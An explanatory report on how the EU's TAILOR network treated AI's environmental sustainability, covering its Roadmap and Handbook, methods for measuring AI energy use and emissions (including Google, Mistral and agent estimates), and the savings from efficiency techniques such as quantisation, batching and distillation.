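# Environmental sustainability of AI as a research problem of the TAILOR network

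## Why did TAILOR count sustainability as part of trustworthy AI?

The environmental sustainability of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns the electricity, water and raw materials used to build and run AI systems, and the resulting greenhouse gas emissions. TAILOR, a research network that the European Union funded from 2020 to 2024, made it one of six dimensions of trustworthy AI, alongside explainability, safety, fairness, accountability and privacy. The network's full title was "Foundations of Trustworthy AI - Integrating Reasoning, Learning and Optimization". *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*, a report in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, gives its start date as September 2020 and lists 54 partners in 20 European countries, with around 100 other laboratories taking part as members. Linköping University in Sweden led the consortium.

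Many of the best-known AI systems rely on learning alone, in which a program adjusts itself to data until its output is good enough. TAILOR wanted to combine learning with two long-established branches of AI, reasoning (drawing conclusions from facts and rules that people have written down) and optimisation (searching for the best solution that a set of constraints allows). Its members thought that systems relying only on data were too often black boxes that nobody could inspect, and that this was one reason people lacked trust in AI.

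Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A large language model has billions of them. Inference is the computation the finished model performs each time somebody uses it. Developers do the training up front, while the total computation for inference grows with the number of users. Foundation models require a lot of computation for both. Researchers at Stanford coined the term "foundation models" in the summer of 2021, almost a year after TAILOR began, for huge models that developers train on huge amounts of data with no specific task in view and then adapt to many tasks with a shorter round of training. TAILOR had not planned for these models, but it added a section on them to its *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap*, its main statement of what European research should do between 2022 and 2030.

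### How sustainability got onto the list

The European Commission had not asked for it. TAILOR won its money under a call known as ICT-48-2020, part of the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme, which offered to fund up to four networks of AI laboratories and suggested up to €12 million for each. The call text, CORDIS's *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, lists explainability, freedom from bias, safety, reliability and verifiability under trusted AI, followed by an "etc." It also names hardware for AI and "AI at the edge", meaning AI that runs on devices close to where the data arise. It contains nothing on energy use or environmental impact. The nearest thing is a remark that networks should use data from Copernicus, the EU's Earth-observation programme, where relevant. The Commission did, on the other hand, want proof of computing power: applicants had to show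 access to high-performance machines, graphics processors and storage. (A later call, CORDIS's *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI*, did put energy in its title.)

Sustainability came from an older document. In 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members, and in April 2019 the group published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

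- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Two members of the group, Gry Hasselbalch and Aimee van Wynsberghe, later wrote about the sixth requirement in *Artificial Intelligence, Power and Sustainability*. In the wording they quote, AI systems should benefit all human beings, "including future generations", and take into account the environment, "including other living beings".

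By the time the consortium formed, "trustworthy AI" had an official European meaning that included the environment. CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories with many members in TAILOR, already listed sustainability among the project's dimensions in its account of the Commission's selection. The consortium reduced the guidelines' seven requirements to six dimensions by no longer listing human agency and oversight separately, and it shortened "societal and environmental well-being" to "sustainability". The second version of the network's online encyclopedia, the Handbook of Trustworthy AI, returned to seven chapters, one for each requirement. On its front page, TAILOR acknowledges that it focuses "more on the sustainability of AI than on societal wellbeing".

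TAILOR gives little justification for including sustainability beyond copying the seven requirements into its Roadmap and calling them pillars for building trust and encouraging the uptake of AI.

### What the Roadmap asked for

According to TAILOR's *Contribute to the Roadmap for Trustworthy AI 2020-2030* (2022), Michela Milano and Marc Schoenauer were the Roadmap's main authors, and more than 80 people discussed a first draft at a workshop in February 2022. The network intended the Roadmap to guide the Commission's future funding and promised a second, final version. TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap 2022-2030* (2024), a notice from December 2024, still describes it as the first version and a "living document".

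The draft's section on sustainability is little more than a page long. It begins by calling AI's position "ambiguous", citing a 2021 report by the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. TAILOR writes that AI already helps with problems related to climate change, but that AI computation is also responsible for "a large part" of the carbon emissions of information technology. The draft gives no figure for that part, so a reader cannot tell whether the harm is of the same order as the help.

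The draft also argues that Europe needs large computers if AI is to benefit the environment, "at least in the short and medium term", because deep learning and several of TAILOR's own research themes require them, along with large amounts of data. Most universities do not have such computers. The draft cites the United States, where researchers were asking for a national computing resource and the National Science Foundation had received 80 applications from institutions that wanted to host one. Europe was behind, and TAILOR wanted it to catch up quickly.

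The section then calls for research into reducing AI's own energy consumption and carbon footprint, above all in deep learning, for instance by compressing networks or learning from less data. It proposes making energy efficiency "another metric" in the design of AI systems, as the draft also suggests for explainability. The sentence making this proposal breaks off after "in order to achieve", so the draft doesn't state the metric's purpose. The last paragraph gives industry two motives for taking part, cost and reputation, and recommends running suitable models close to the source of their data.

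The draft asks for both more machines and lower energy use, which is an awkward combination. It proposes to build now and let research bring consumption down later. It sets no date for that reduction and no limit on consumption in the meantime, and it doesn't estimate how much climate benefit would justify a given amount of computing.

A better defence, which the draft does not make, is that research on efficiency itself needs large machines. Showing that a small model can do the work of a large one requires the large one for comparison. If only companies own machines of that size, only companies can do this research, and nobody outside can check it. A shared public facility would then be needed to learn how to use less. But this justifies only a facility for studying efficiency, and TAILOR wanted hardware for other reasons too. The section on foundation models appeals to sovereignty. It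 argues that firms outside Europe build most of the large language models, and that Europe should pool its computers, such as the German machine JUWELS with its more than 4,000 graphics processors, to train its own. Training these additional models would increase the number of training runs worldwide.

Using efficiency as a design metric does not resolve the conflict either, because it measures the energy each job uses, while new infrastructure affects how many jobs people run. If a new method halves the energy of a training run and researchers respond with three times as many runs, consumption rises by 50%. The two requests are compatible only if someone also tracks total consumption, and the draft does not assign anyone that task.

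Other sections of the draft also briefly raise the concern. The section on combining different kinds of AI urges "all responsible researchers" to resist the trend towards ever more data and computing and to work on "frugal AI". The section on automated AI, software that chooses and configures algorithms for people who are not experts, says that easy-to-use tools would prevent mistakes that waste computing power. It also mentions accepting a less accurate but simpler model for environmental reasons. The only footprint figure is in the section on foundation models, which says that a single language model can cause more than 626,000 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2 emissions, as much as five cars over their lifetimes. TAILOR does not name the model or the source, or specify what the figure includes.

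The Roadmap's closing recommendations do not mention sustainability. One of them calls for metrics of how far a system is "explainable, safe, robust, fair, accountable", which is the Roadmap's own list without sustainability and privacy. The omission may have been careless, since privacy is missing too, but it is still a flaw in a document meant to guide funders' spending.

### The Handbook chapter

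Andrea Rossi, Andrea Visentin and Barry O'Sullivan wrote the entry on environmental sustainability in TAILOR's *Handbook on Trustworthy AI*. The entry exists in two versions, which the network's timetable in the Handbook scheduled for June 2022 and June 2024 (months 22 and 46 of the project).

The first version, TAILOR's *Sustainability*, takes its main distinction from a 2021 article by van Wynsberghe. "AI for sustainability" is the use of AI for environmental ends, such as forecasting the weather to get more out of wind and solar power. "Sustainability of AI" concerns the environmental impact of AI itself, and the chapter's examples are the computation used in training and the CO2 emitted. Rossi, Visentin and O'Sullivan call the first branch the more developed one. TAILOR's own activities support this view. The programme for its industry workshop on energy and sustainability, TAILOR and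 VISION's *Theme Development Workshop* (2023), began with a session on using AI to make other things more energy-efficient.

The chapter's stated focus is issues specific to AI, because the literature covers them less. Its eight keywords are Green AI, power-aware computing, cloud computing, edge computing, data centre, cradle-to-cradle design, resource prediction and resource allocation. Hardly any of these are specific to AI, and most are terms used by people who run data centres. The entry on resource allocation is about sharing out scarce machines profitably, and mentions cost and response time but not energy. Even "Green AI" appears as a synonym for Green IT, the effort to make, run and dispose of computers with less environmental damage. In machine-learning research, the term has a narrower meaning: work that measures success by the amount of computation used as well as by accuracy.

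The entry on power-aware computing comes closest to explaining a mechanism. Lowering a processor's frequency reduces the power it draws but makes the job take longer. The chapter describes this as a possible compromise, but it may not save any energy. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a processor that draws half the power for twice as long uses the same amount of energy.

The chapter defines the sustainability of AI as the question of how to measure the environmental impact of developing and using models, but it contains no measurement procedure and no footprint figure for any model. Its most quantitative statement is that a huge data centre consumes as much power as a small town.

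The second version, TAILOR's *Societal and Environmental Wellbeing*, keeps the environmental text and adds nine keywords. One is "Sustainable AI", which covers both of van Wynsberghe's branches in a single sentence. The other eight are social, including emotional attachment to chatbots, propaganda, social scoring and the effect of AI on jobs. The chapter grew in response to large language models, which had become a mass product in the two years between the versions. Almost all of the new material is on social topics, which the Handbook's front page describes as the lesser interest.

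The TAILOR Handbook adopts van Wynsberghe's two branches of sustainable AI, but it describes the second through measurements of carbon emissions from training, which is narrower than her definition. She defines sustainable AI, as quoted by Hasselbalch and Van Wynsberghe, as a movement to change the whole life cycle of AI products "towards greater ecological integrity and social justice". Hasselbalch and Van Wynsberghe add that the sustainability of AI "cannot be reduced to measuring the carbon emissions from training AI algorithms".

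### Is it a matter of trust?

TAILOR opens the Roadmap with a radiologist who uses AI to read scans, a broker who uses it to predict share prices and a passenger in a self-driving car, and asks how each of them can trust the system. Knowing how much electricity it uses would not help them much. A program that reads scans can be accurate, fair to every group of patients and open about its reasons, and still use ten times the energy it needs. The definition of trust that the Roadmap borrows from research on humans and robots also leaves out waste. It describes trust as an attitude of one party towards another, made up of beliefs and expectations under uncertainty and risk, where the beliefs are about what the other party is capable of.

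Some later agendas separate sustainability from trustworthy AI. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has four themes (practice, co-design, accountability and regulation), none of them on the environment. ELIAS (2025), a European research agenda, covers both subjects but in separate pillars, "AI for a Sustainable Planet" and "Trustworthy AI for Individuals".

This objection would also exclude much of what fairness, safety and privacy cover, because all three protect people who never chose to rely on the AI in question. A bank's lending model may serve the bank well while it turns down applicants unfairly. A self-driving car must be safe for pedestrians as well as passengers, and a patient whose records were used as training data may never encounter the resulting system. If harm to these people counts, it is hard to see why harm to people who live beside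 a mine or a data centre, or who have not yet been born, should not.

Hasselbalch and Van Wynsberghe make the case for such outsiders most fully. They point to the workers who mine the metals for AI hardware and to people whose backyards fill up with electronic waste, and call both groups "voiceless" in the debate about AI. They also warn of lock-in, where a society that has built AI into its infrastructure may be unable to change course even if the infrastructure proves unsustainable. This is a strong argument for caring about AI's footprint, but it is less clearly an argument about trust, because it is based on justice and power and would be just as strong without the word "trustworthy". It also goes further than TAILOR did, because it raises the question of whether to build a given system at all, while the Roadmap covers only how to build it with less energy.

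Researchers on AI's footprint seldom argue this way. In *The ethics in sustainable AI*, Kudina, van Uffelen and colleagues (2026) searched a large database of scholarly literature in March 2024 and narrowed 742 English-language records to 92 papers on the environmental impact of AI itself. By their classification, 66 papers treat the impact as a technological problem, 19 as an ethical one and 7 as a financial one. Trust is not among these framings. That is only weak evidence that scholars reject the connection, because a paper that made it would probably have been counted among the 19, and Kudina and colleagues concede that their search may underrepresent philosophy. Two other counts are more informative. The review found no ethical issue beyond the impact itself in 57 of the papers, and only three papers mention the option of not developing or deploying a system.

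Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "trustworthy". If a system is trustworthy when users have good reason to rely on it, sustainability is mostly a separate matter. As TAILOR explains on the Handbook's front page, the expert group defined trustworthy AI more broadly, as lawful, ethical and robust, and concern for the environment falls under "ethical" without further argument. TAILOR used both meanings in the same Roadmap and never chose between them. Under the broader meaning, TAILOR was right to include sustainability, though "responsible AI" would have been a plainer name.

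Whatever the list is called, it is practical to keep sustainability on it because sustainability conflicts with the other items. Kudina and colleagues found six papers on the trade-off between energy and accuracy, two on sustainability and privacy, and one on environmental impact and fairness. A team that shrinks a model to save electricity may make it less fair, and is more likely to notice if it checks both properties together. TAILOR named such tensions between dimensions as a long-term research subject, although its example was accuracy against fairness.

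Sustainability fits even the narrow meaning of trustworthy AI when energy use directly affects the user. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness Properties* includes sustainability and defines it as more efficient use of the system's own energy budget, or of the energy that goes into its design, production and supply chain. A battery-powered drone, for example, can stay in the air longer if it uses its own energy more efficiently. The agency's entry for sustainability lists "None" under "metrics".

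## How are the energy use and carbon footprint of an AI system measured?

TAILOR's Handbook treats the sustainability of AI as a measurement problem but gives no method. Researchers do have one, and its core is four lines of arithmetic:

1. Chip-hours = operations ÷ operations per hour that one chip achieves
2. Energy = chip-hours × power per chip × PUE
3. Operational emissions = energy × carbon intensity
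4. Total emissions = operational emissions + a share of embodied emissions

Operations are counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Processing the token takes two of these, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes four. Inference does not adjust parameters, so it takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token.

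The calculation uses the speed the chips achieve in practice. In large training runs, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40% of the speed on the data sheet is a good result. The figure for power comes from the data sheet or a meter. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and power conversion add 20% to the equipment's energy use.

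Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, measured in grams of CO2 equivalent. Official statistics give averages for most grids. Embodied emissions come from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware. Analysts usually spread these emissions over the hardware's working life, so they assign 1% of a chip's embodied emissions to a job that occupies it for 1% of that life.

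As an illustration, take a language model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

- **Operations:** 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- **Chip-hours:** about 4.4 million, at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip
- **Energy:** about 3.7 gigawatt-hours (GWh), at 700 W per chip and a PUE of 1.2
- **Operational emissions:** about 184 tonnes of CO2 on a very clean grid (50 g/kWh), or 2,570 tonnes on one that burns mostly coal (700 g/kWh)

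For the same model, the choice of grid changes the result fourteenfold. The example omits the other parts of the servers, failed and exploratory runs, and embodied emissions, which lowers the estimate. It also assumes that every chip always draws its full rated power, which raises the estimate.

Meta's published description of Llama 3 (2024) can be used to check this estimate. Training the 70-billion-parameter version on about 15 trillion tokens took 6.4 million hours on chips rated at 700 W. That is nearly 50% more than in the example, and implies an average speed of about 2.7 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. Slower computing, restarts or extra runs could all explain the gap, but Meta does not break the hours down. An outsider who knows a model's size, training data and chips can still get within a factor of two of the real figure, but outsiders know none of these for most leading commercial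 models.

### Meters, sensors and software

Anyone who owns the machine can measure its energy use directly. A wall meter records all the electricity the computer draws, but it can't separate two jobs running at once and doesn't include the building's cooling. Sensors on the chips give finer readings but leave out parts such as fans and the power supply. Software trackers such as CodeCarbon read those sensors every few seconds, add up the energy and multiply it by the carbon intensity of the local electricity to estimate emissions. The crudest tools skip the sensors and multiply a chip's rated power by the running time.

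*Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) compared two popular tools, CodeCarbon and the ML Emissions Calculator, with a cheap wall meter read by a camera, using 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on one workstation. Both tools were wrong by up to 40%. CodeCarbon's estimates were always too low. The calculator assumes constant power, here set to 300 W, so its estimates were too high for small models and too low for the largest, one of which drew 534 W. Data-centre servers are built differently from workstations, and Fischer tested only inference, so these percentages may not carry over to large training runs.

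An earlier comparison, *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023), found an even wider spread between tools. Across two experiments on three machines, CodeCarbon's readings were 80–102% of a wattmeter's, CarbonTracker's 64–90%, Eco2AI's 50–87% and Experiment Impact Tracker's 13–89%. The last two tools are designed to isolate one program's consumption from the rest of the machine's, so part of their shortfall is intentional.

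*Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) reports that CodeCarbon's readings were lower than a power meter's by a nearly constant amount. A laboratory could therefore measure that gap once and add it to later readings.

Estimates made without access to the machine can be much less accurate. The Roadmap's only footprint figure, the lifetime emissions of five cars, matches a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues. That estimate was for an automated search through many candidate designs for a language model, which takes far more computation than training one model. *Evaluating the Energy Consumption of Machine Learning* (Rodriguez, Degioanni and colleagues, 2024) recounts that researchers at Google later said the energy estimate was 18.7 times too high for an average organisation, and the emissions estimate 88 times too high for an efficient one like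 Google. Google's better hardware, data centres and electricity explain only the difference between those two numbers. TAILOR repeated the original figure in 2022, after the correction had appeared.

Even an accurate meter can give misleading results if the workload is unrealistic. Commercial services process many users' requests in batches, so that one pass through the model's parameters serves all of them, whereas some benchmarks run one request at a time. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites two sets of measurements of the same open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. One implies about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour and the other about 3,600. This sixfold difference is far larger than the errors Fischer found in the software.

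A company that buys AI as a service cannot directly measure the hardware it uses. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), an accounting framework from the firm Watershed, gives the example of a customer that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. Multiplying that spending by an average emission factor gives 13.4 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, while an estimate based on token counts gives 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes. Some cloud providers offer emissions dashboards, but *Green AI* (Rojahn and Grum, 2025), a review of 103 studies, found that these often omit water and the supply chain.

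### What Google counted

Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from the system boundary, which defines what a figure counts. Elsworth and colleagues, all at Google, used an unusually wide boundary for the company's Gemini assistant. They recorded the power drawn by the machines running every model behind the service, including small models that only route or rank prompts. They then added the consumption of idle machines, multiplied the total by PUE and divided it by the number of prompts.

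Elsworth and colleagues found that the median text prompt to Google's AI in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, and ordinary processors and memory used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines kept ready for surges in demand used 0.02 Wh, as did the data centre's overhead. Counting only the active AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres, as a typical benchmark would, lowered the figure to 0.10 Wh.

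*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy used by AI inference and records what each one counts. Of the 132 that give an energy value, only one fully counts idle capacity.

Google's figure covers only text prompts and excludes training, outside networks and users' devices. To calculate the median, Elsworth and colleagues ranked Gemini's models by their average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt and reported that model's average. They chose this method because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort a mean. The result fairly describes a typical prompt, but calculating Gemini's total consumption from the number of prompts would require the mean, which Google did not publish.

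### Carbon and water

A location-based carbon figure uses the average carbon intensity of the data centre's local grid. A market-based figure gives the company credit for clean electricity it has contracted to buy. For 2024, Google's location-based intensity was 345 g/kWh and its market-based intensity was 94 g/kWh.

Elsworth and colleagues used the market-based figure and calculated 0.03 g of CO2 equivalent per prompt, of which about 0.023 g comes from electricity and 0.010 g mostly from making the hardware. With the location-based figure, electricity accounts for 0.083 g and the total is about 0.09 g, nearly three times as much. Market-based accounting rewards companies for paying for clean power, but their contracts do not change which power stations supply the local grid when a prompt arrives. Since the two methods measure different things, a company should publish both results.

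The rules for how companies report contracts of this kind are still changing. *Actions and Market Instruments* (2026), a draft from GHG Protocol, which sets the main carbon accounting standards, is meant to settle them. Gas turbines on a data centre's own site are a further problem because grid averages don't include them. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, roughly 30% of planned US data-centre capacity is to have its own generation, most of it gas.

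Assumptions about the site can affect an emissions estimate more than any other factor. By default, Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, a public tool for comparing models, assumes on-site gas power at 640 g/kWh and a PUE of 1.45, the US average. Google reports 94 g/kWh and a PUE of 1.09. The estimated operational emissions of the same computation are therefore nine times as high with the dashboard's defaults as with Google's figures.

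Measurements of water use have the same boundary problem. Elsworth and colleagues report 0.26 millilitres per prompt, which counts only the water that evaporates when Google cools its data centres. Power stations in the United States also consume about 4.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour that data centres use. At that rate, Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt would need another 1.1 millilitres, about four times the published amount.

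### Mistral's life-cycle analysis

The French developer Mistral AI used a different boundary in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), which covers the manufacture of servers as well as their electricity and uses location-based accounting. Mistral AI worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the results. For a 400-token answer from its assistant, the company reports 1.14 g of CO2 equivalent and 45 millilitres of water. It also reports the depletion of scarce minerals, which almost nobody else does.

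Mistral's carbon figure per answer is more than thirty times Google's, or about twelve times if Google's emissions are calculated with the location-based method. The remaining difference could come from Mistral's wider measurement boundary, longer answers or a less efficient service, but outsiders can't tell which because Mistral gives no energy figure. The two companies' water figures also do not cover the same things, although Elsworth and colleagues describe Google's as orders of magnitude below Mistral's.

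Mistral AI reports 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water for the model itself, Mistral Large 2. The emissions are eight times the coal-grid result in the worked example. Mistral AI calls this the footprint of "training" but dates it "after 18 months of usage", so some of the total may come from use. If all of it comes from training, the model would have to give about 18 billion answers before emissions from its use equalled those from training.

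The share of a model's training footprint assigned to each answer depends on how many answers the model gives before its developer retires it, and developers keep that number secret. In Watershed's example, training makes up from 32% to 56% of the customer's footprint, depending on the assumption. Embodied emissions are just as uncertain. They make up a significant part of Mistral's total, but the company had to approximate them because there is no reliable inventory of what goes into a graphics processor.

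Some critics think even these boundaries are too narrow. In *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion*, Kolasi argues that technology companies prefer to count operational energy and carbon because these are easy to measure and easy to obscure with offsets, while they leave out the steel, concrete and silicon. This is only partly fair to Google and Mistral, which both include hardware. Elsworth and colleagues also found that electricity causes most of a prompt's emissions. But they did not count the buildings, and hardware's share will grow as electricity gets cleaner. Hardware makes up about 11% of Google's figure under location-based accounting and 30% under market-based accounting.

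The opposite criticism is that outsiders' estimates are too high. Watershed's framework cites a finding that benchmarks overstate the energy of inference by 4 to 20 times because they lack the batching and other energy savings of a commercial service. It concludes that companies would look better if they published their data, but few have done so. Among the sources that Bahi reviewed, only Google, OpenAI and Mistral give figures per query. OpenAI's figure, 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, came from a blog post by its chief executive that did not explain the method. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that no AI company has published a comparison of its own models' energy use.

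### Reasoning models and agents

Google's figure describes a short exchange with a chatbot in 2025. Since then, use has shifted towards reasoning models, which generate long hidden working before they answer, and agents, which call a model again and again while they search, write code and test it. Bahi adjusted the published estimates to a common boundary of servers plus building overhead and took the median for each kind of task:

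| Task | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 5 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 2 |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 2 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 2 |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 2 |
| One task for an agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 |

The first row is fairly reliable, since five estimates for ordinary chat services, by different groups, lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The reasoning figure is much weaker because nine of its ten estimates come from a single study that modelled commercial services from the outside. Other researchers build on such numbers. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) estimates the energy use of agents by converting one modelled value, 33.8 Wh for a long prompt to GPT-5 with heavy reasoning, to energy per token.

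The agent figure comes from Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, in which the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. He estimated that this used about 170 kWh of electricity, or 150 Wh per prompt, about 600 times the energy of a chat prompt.

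The token counts are exact, but the energy is an estimate. About 96% of the tokens were text that the agent had already processed and was rereading from memory, which takes less energy than processing new text. Nobody outside the companies knows how much less. Hausfather assumed 10% of the energy, because Anthropic charges 10% of the price for reread text, and tried 1% and 25% as limits. Price is an unreliable guide to energy, though. Sustainable AI Group, the research company behind the CLEER dashboard, found that the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use in about one in five comparisons.

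The group measured the energy use of more than 20 open models on known hardware. It then matched closed models such as GPT and Claude to the open models that perform most like them, and inferred the closed models' energy use from those measurements. Gemini runs on Google's own chips, whose energy use outsiders cannot measure directly, so the group based its Gemini estimates on chip energy figures that Google has published. The group estimates that a typical agent session uses 27 times the energy of a typical chat session with the same model, and a heavy one more than 100 times. This conflicts less with Hausfather's ratio of 600 than it seems to, because he is a heavy user and compared his prompts with Google's median prompt, which runs on a different and probably smaller model. Another programmer, Simon Couch, estimated that his median session with the same agent used 41 Wh, compared with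 about 600 Wh for Hausfather's.

Researchers have directly measured the energy use of agents only on hardware they control. *AgentStop* (2026) reports about 3.0 Wh for a failed programming task and 0.35 Wh for a failed web search, using small open models on consumer devices. A programming task could take 50 to 60 calls to the model. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) found that energy use generally rises with the complexity of the agent's set-up. These measurements support the view that agents use far more energy than chat, but they can't confirm the 150 Wh figure, because the models are much smaller than the ones Hausfather used and no provider has published a measurement of a commercial agent.

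## Which methods make AI more efficient, and how much do they save?

Since computation grows with both parameters and tokens, developers can save energy by using fewer parameters, processing fewer tokens or reducing the energy each operation uses. Most of the techniques in the Roadmap do one of these. For training, TAILOR lists symbolic constraints, quantisation, data compression, incremental learning and learning from very few examples. For inference, it lists network reduction, distillation and "local symbolic models". It doesn't estimate how much any of them would save.

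### Quantisation

Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. The software divides each parameter by a scale S and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. S is the range of the original values divided by the range of the available whole numbers. If the parameters run from −1 to 1 and the whole numbers from −127 to 127, S is about 0.0079. A parameter of 0.3 becomes 38, which converts back to 0.299.

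Much of the saving comes from moving less data. A chip has to read a model's parameters from memory each time it generates a token, and 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 70 at 8 bits. In *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility* (2026), chips running a reasoning model of this size used 1,883 kilojoules to process a set of prompts at 16 bits and 1,086 at 8 bits, a saving of 42%. Lowering the chips' frequency, which the Handbook lists under power-aware computing, saved 29% on its own, and the two methods together saved 61%.

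In the master's thesis *Towards Green AI*, Basta (2026) tested ten quantisation methods on five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The best 8-bit methods cut energy use by up to a factor of four on tasks with one-word answers, and accuracy stayed within about 2.5% of the original. They saved very little energy on long answers. A chip processes the prompt in large blocks, which quantisation speeds up a lot. But it generates the answer one token at a time, and the fixed overheads of quantisation then cancel most of the gain.

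Basta's factor of four overstates the saving for most services, because the baseline was a 32-bit model and most services already run at 16 bits. The result for long answers may be too pessimistic, because Basta avoided specialised serving software to isolate the effect of quantisation. The 42% saving came from a model that ran on such software and had its intermediate results quantised as well as its parameters. For a large model in commercial use, 42% is probably the better guide, although it comes from a single model.

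Batching, which the Roadmap doesn't mention, can save far more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that processing 64 requests at once instead of one cut a chip's energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47. The model stays the same, so the main drawback is a longer wait for each user. Large services already batch requests, so the people who can still save energy this way are mostly those who run their own models.

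### Distillation and network reduction

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". The student learns either from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token or from text the teacher generated. The student takes less energy to run, but published savings usually leave out the energy used to run the teacher for distillation.

In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni (2026) measured the whole distillation process on a single chip, using a teacher with 32 billion parameters. They compared distillation with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the same small model trains further on an existing dataset. Their quality score is the average share of the teacher's benchmark results that the student achieves.

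| Student's parameters | Fine-tuning | Distillation from probabilities | Distillation from written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.0 kWh, quality 0.69 | 16.9 kWh, quality 0.70 | 16.7 kWh, quality 0.71 |
| 7 billion | 19.5 kWh, quality 0.90 | 28.4 kWh, quality 0.78 | 28.3 kWh, quality 0.79 |
| 13 billion | 34.6 kWh, quality 0.99 | 42.5 kWh, quality 0.82 | 40.7 kWh, quality 0.85 |

Running the teacher took about 11 kWh regardless of the student's size. For the smallest student, distillation therefore used 2.4 times as much energy as fine-tuning, with almost no gain in quality. For the larger students, distillation used more energy and gave worse results.

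However, several students can share one teacher's output, and each distilled student needs slightly less training. Distillation breaks even when the number of students equals the teacher's energy divided by the training energy saved per student. For the smallest student and the first kind of distillation, that is 11.0 ÷ (6.3 − 5.2), or 10 students. For the largest, it is about four students, but they would still be of lower quality.

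The usual argument for distillation is that a small model can replace a large one in daily use. Lambert and Luccioni estimate that the 7-billion-parameter model used 0.68 joules per token and the 13-billion one 1.44, so replacing the larger with the smaller would roughly halve the energy. At that rate, the smaller model would have to generate about 52 million tokens, or 130,000 answers of 400 tokens each, to save the 11 kWh used by the teacher. A popular service would reach that number quickly, but a research project might never reach it. Matching the larger model's quality is harder, and in this experiment no distilled student performed as well as the next larger fine-tuned model.

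Network reduction removes parameters that contribute little or replaces large blocks of them with smaller ones. *Accuracy and Consumption analysis from a compressed model by CompactifAI* (2025) tests a model that the company Multiverse Computing compressed. Over 104 questions, the compressed model caused 30% less CO2 than the original with answers of 200 tokens and 39% less with answers of 1,000. Both models ran on the same machine in France, so the percentages apply to energy too. A drop of one or two percentage points in accuracy would change only one or two of the 104 answers, so the test can't rule out a small loss.

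### Learning from less data

Compressing the training data reduces the number of tokens a model has to process. *Compress-Distill* (2026) applies this to distillation by shortening a teacher model's written reasoning before a student model learns from it. This cut the training data for one small student from 635 million tokens to about 100 million or fewer, and its training time from 4.5 chip-hours to less than one. Cutting the texts off early saved about as much, so careful compression is worthwhile only if the student learns more from it. The saving of about four chip-hours per student is small compared with the 705 chip-hours the whole project took, including generating and compressing the texts.

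Few-shot learning means learning a task from a handful of examples, and zero-shot learning means doing it with none. Large language models can often do both if the user describes the task in the prompt, without anyone training a model for it. But examples in a prompt add tokens to every request, and the models that do this well are the very large ones whose energy use worried TAILOR.

Incremental learning updates an existing model with new data instead of retraining it from scratch. Rossi, Visentin and colleagues (2023) timed both methods in *Forecasting Workload in Cloud Computing*, using a network that predicts demand in data centres. Full training took 38 minutes, while updating the network with the latest data took less than three seconds. Updating can also make a model less accurate. When Rossi and colleagues adapted their general model to one data centre at a time, its average squared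 error for processor demand rose by 38%. They suggest that the model had either fitted the new data too closely or lost patterns it had learned elsewhere.

### Symbolic methods

Symbolic background knowledge could reduce the training a model needs, because the model doesn't have to learn what people can write down. For example, a program that plans hospital shifts can start with the rule that nobody works in two wards at once, which a system that relies on data would need many examples to learn. Local symbolic models could also save energy at inference, because applying a short list of rules takes a few comparisons, while even a small neural network can perform millions of multiplications.

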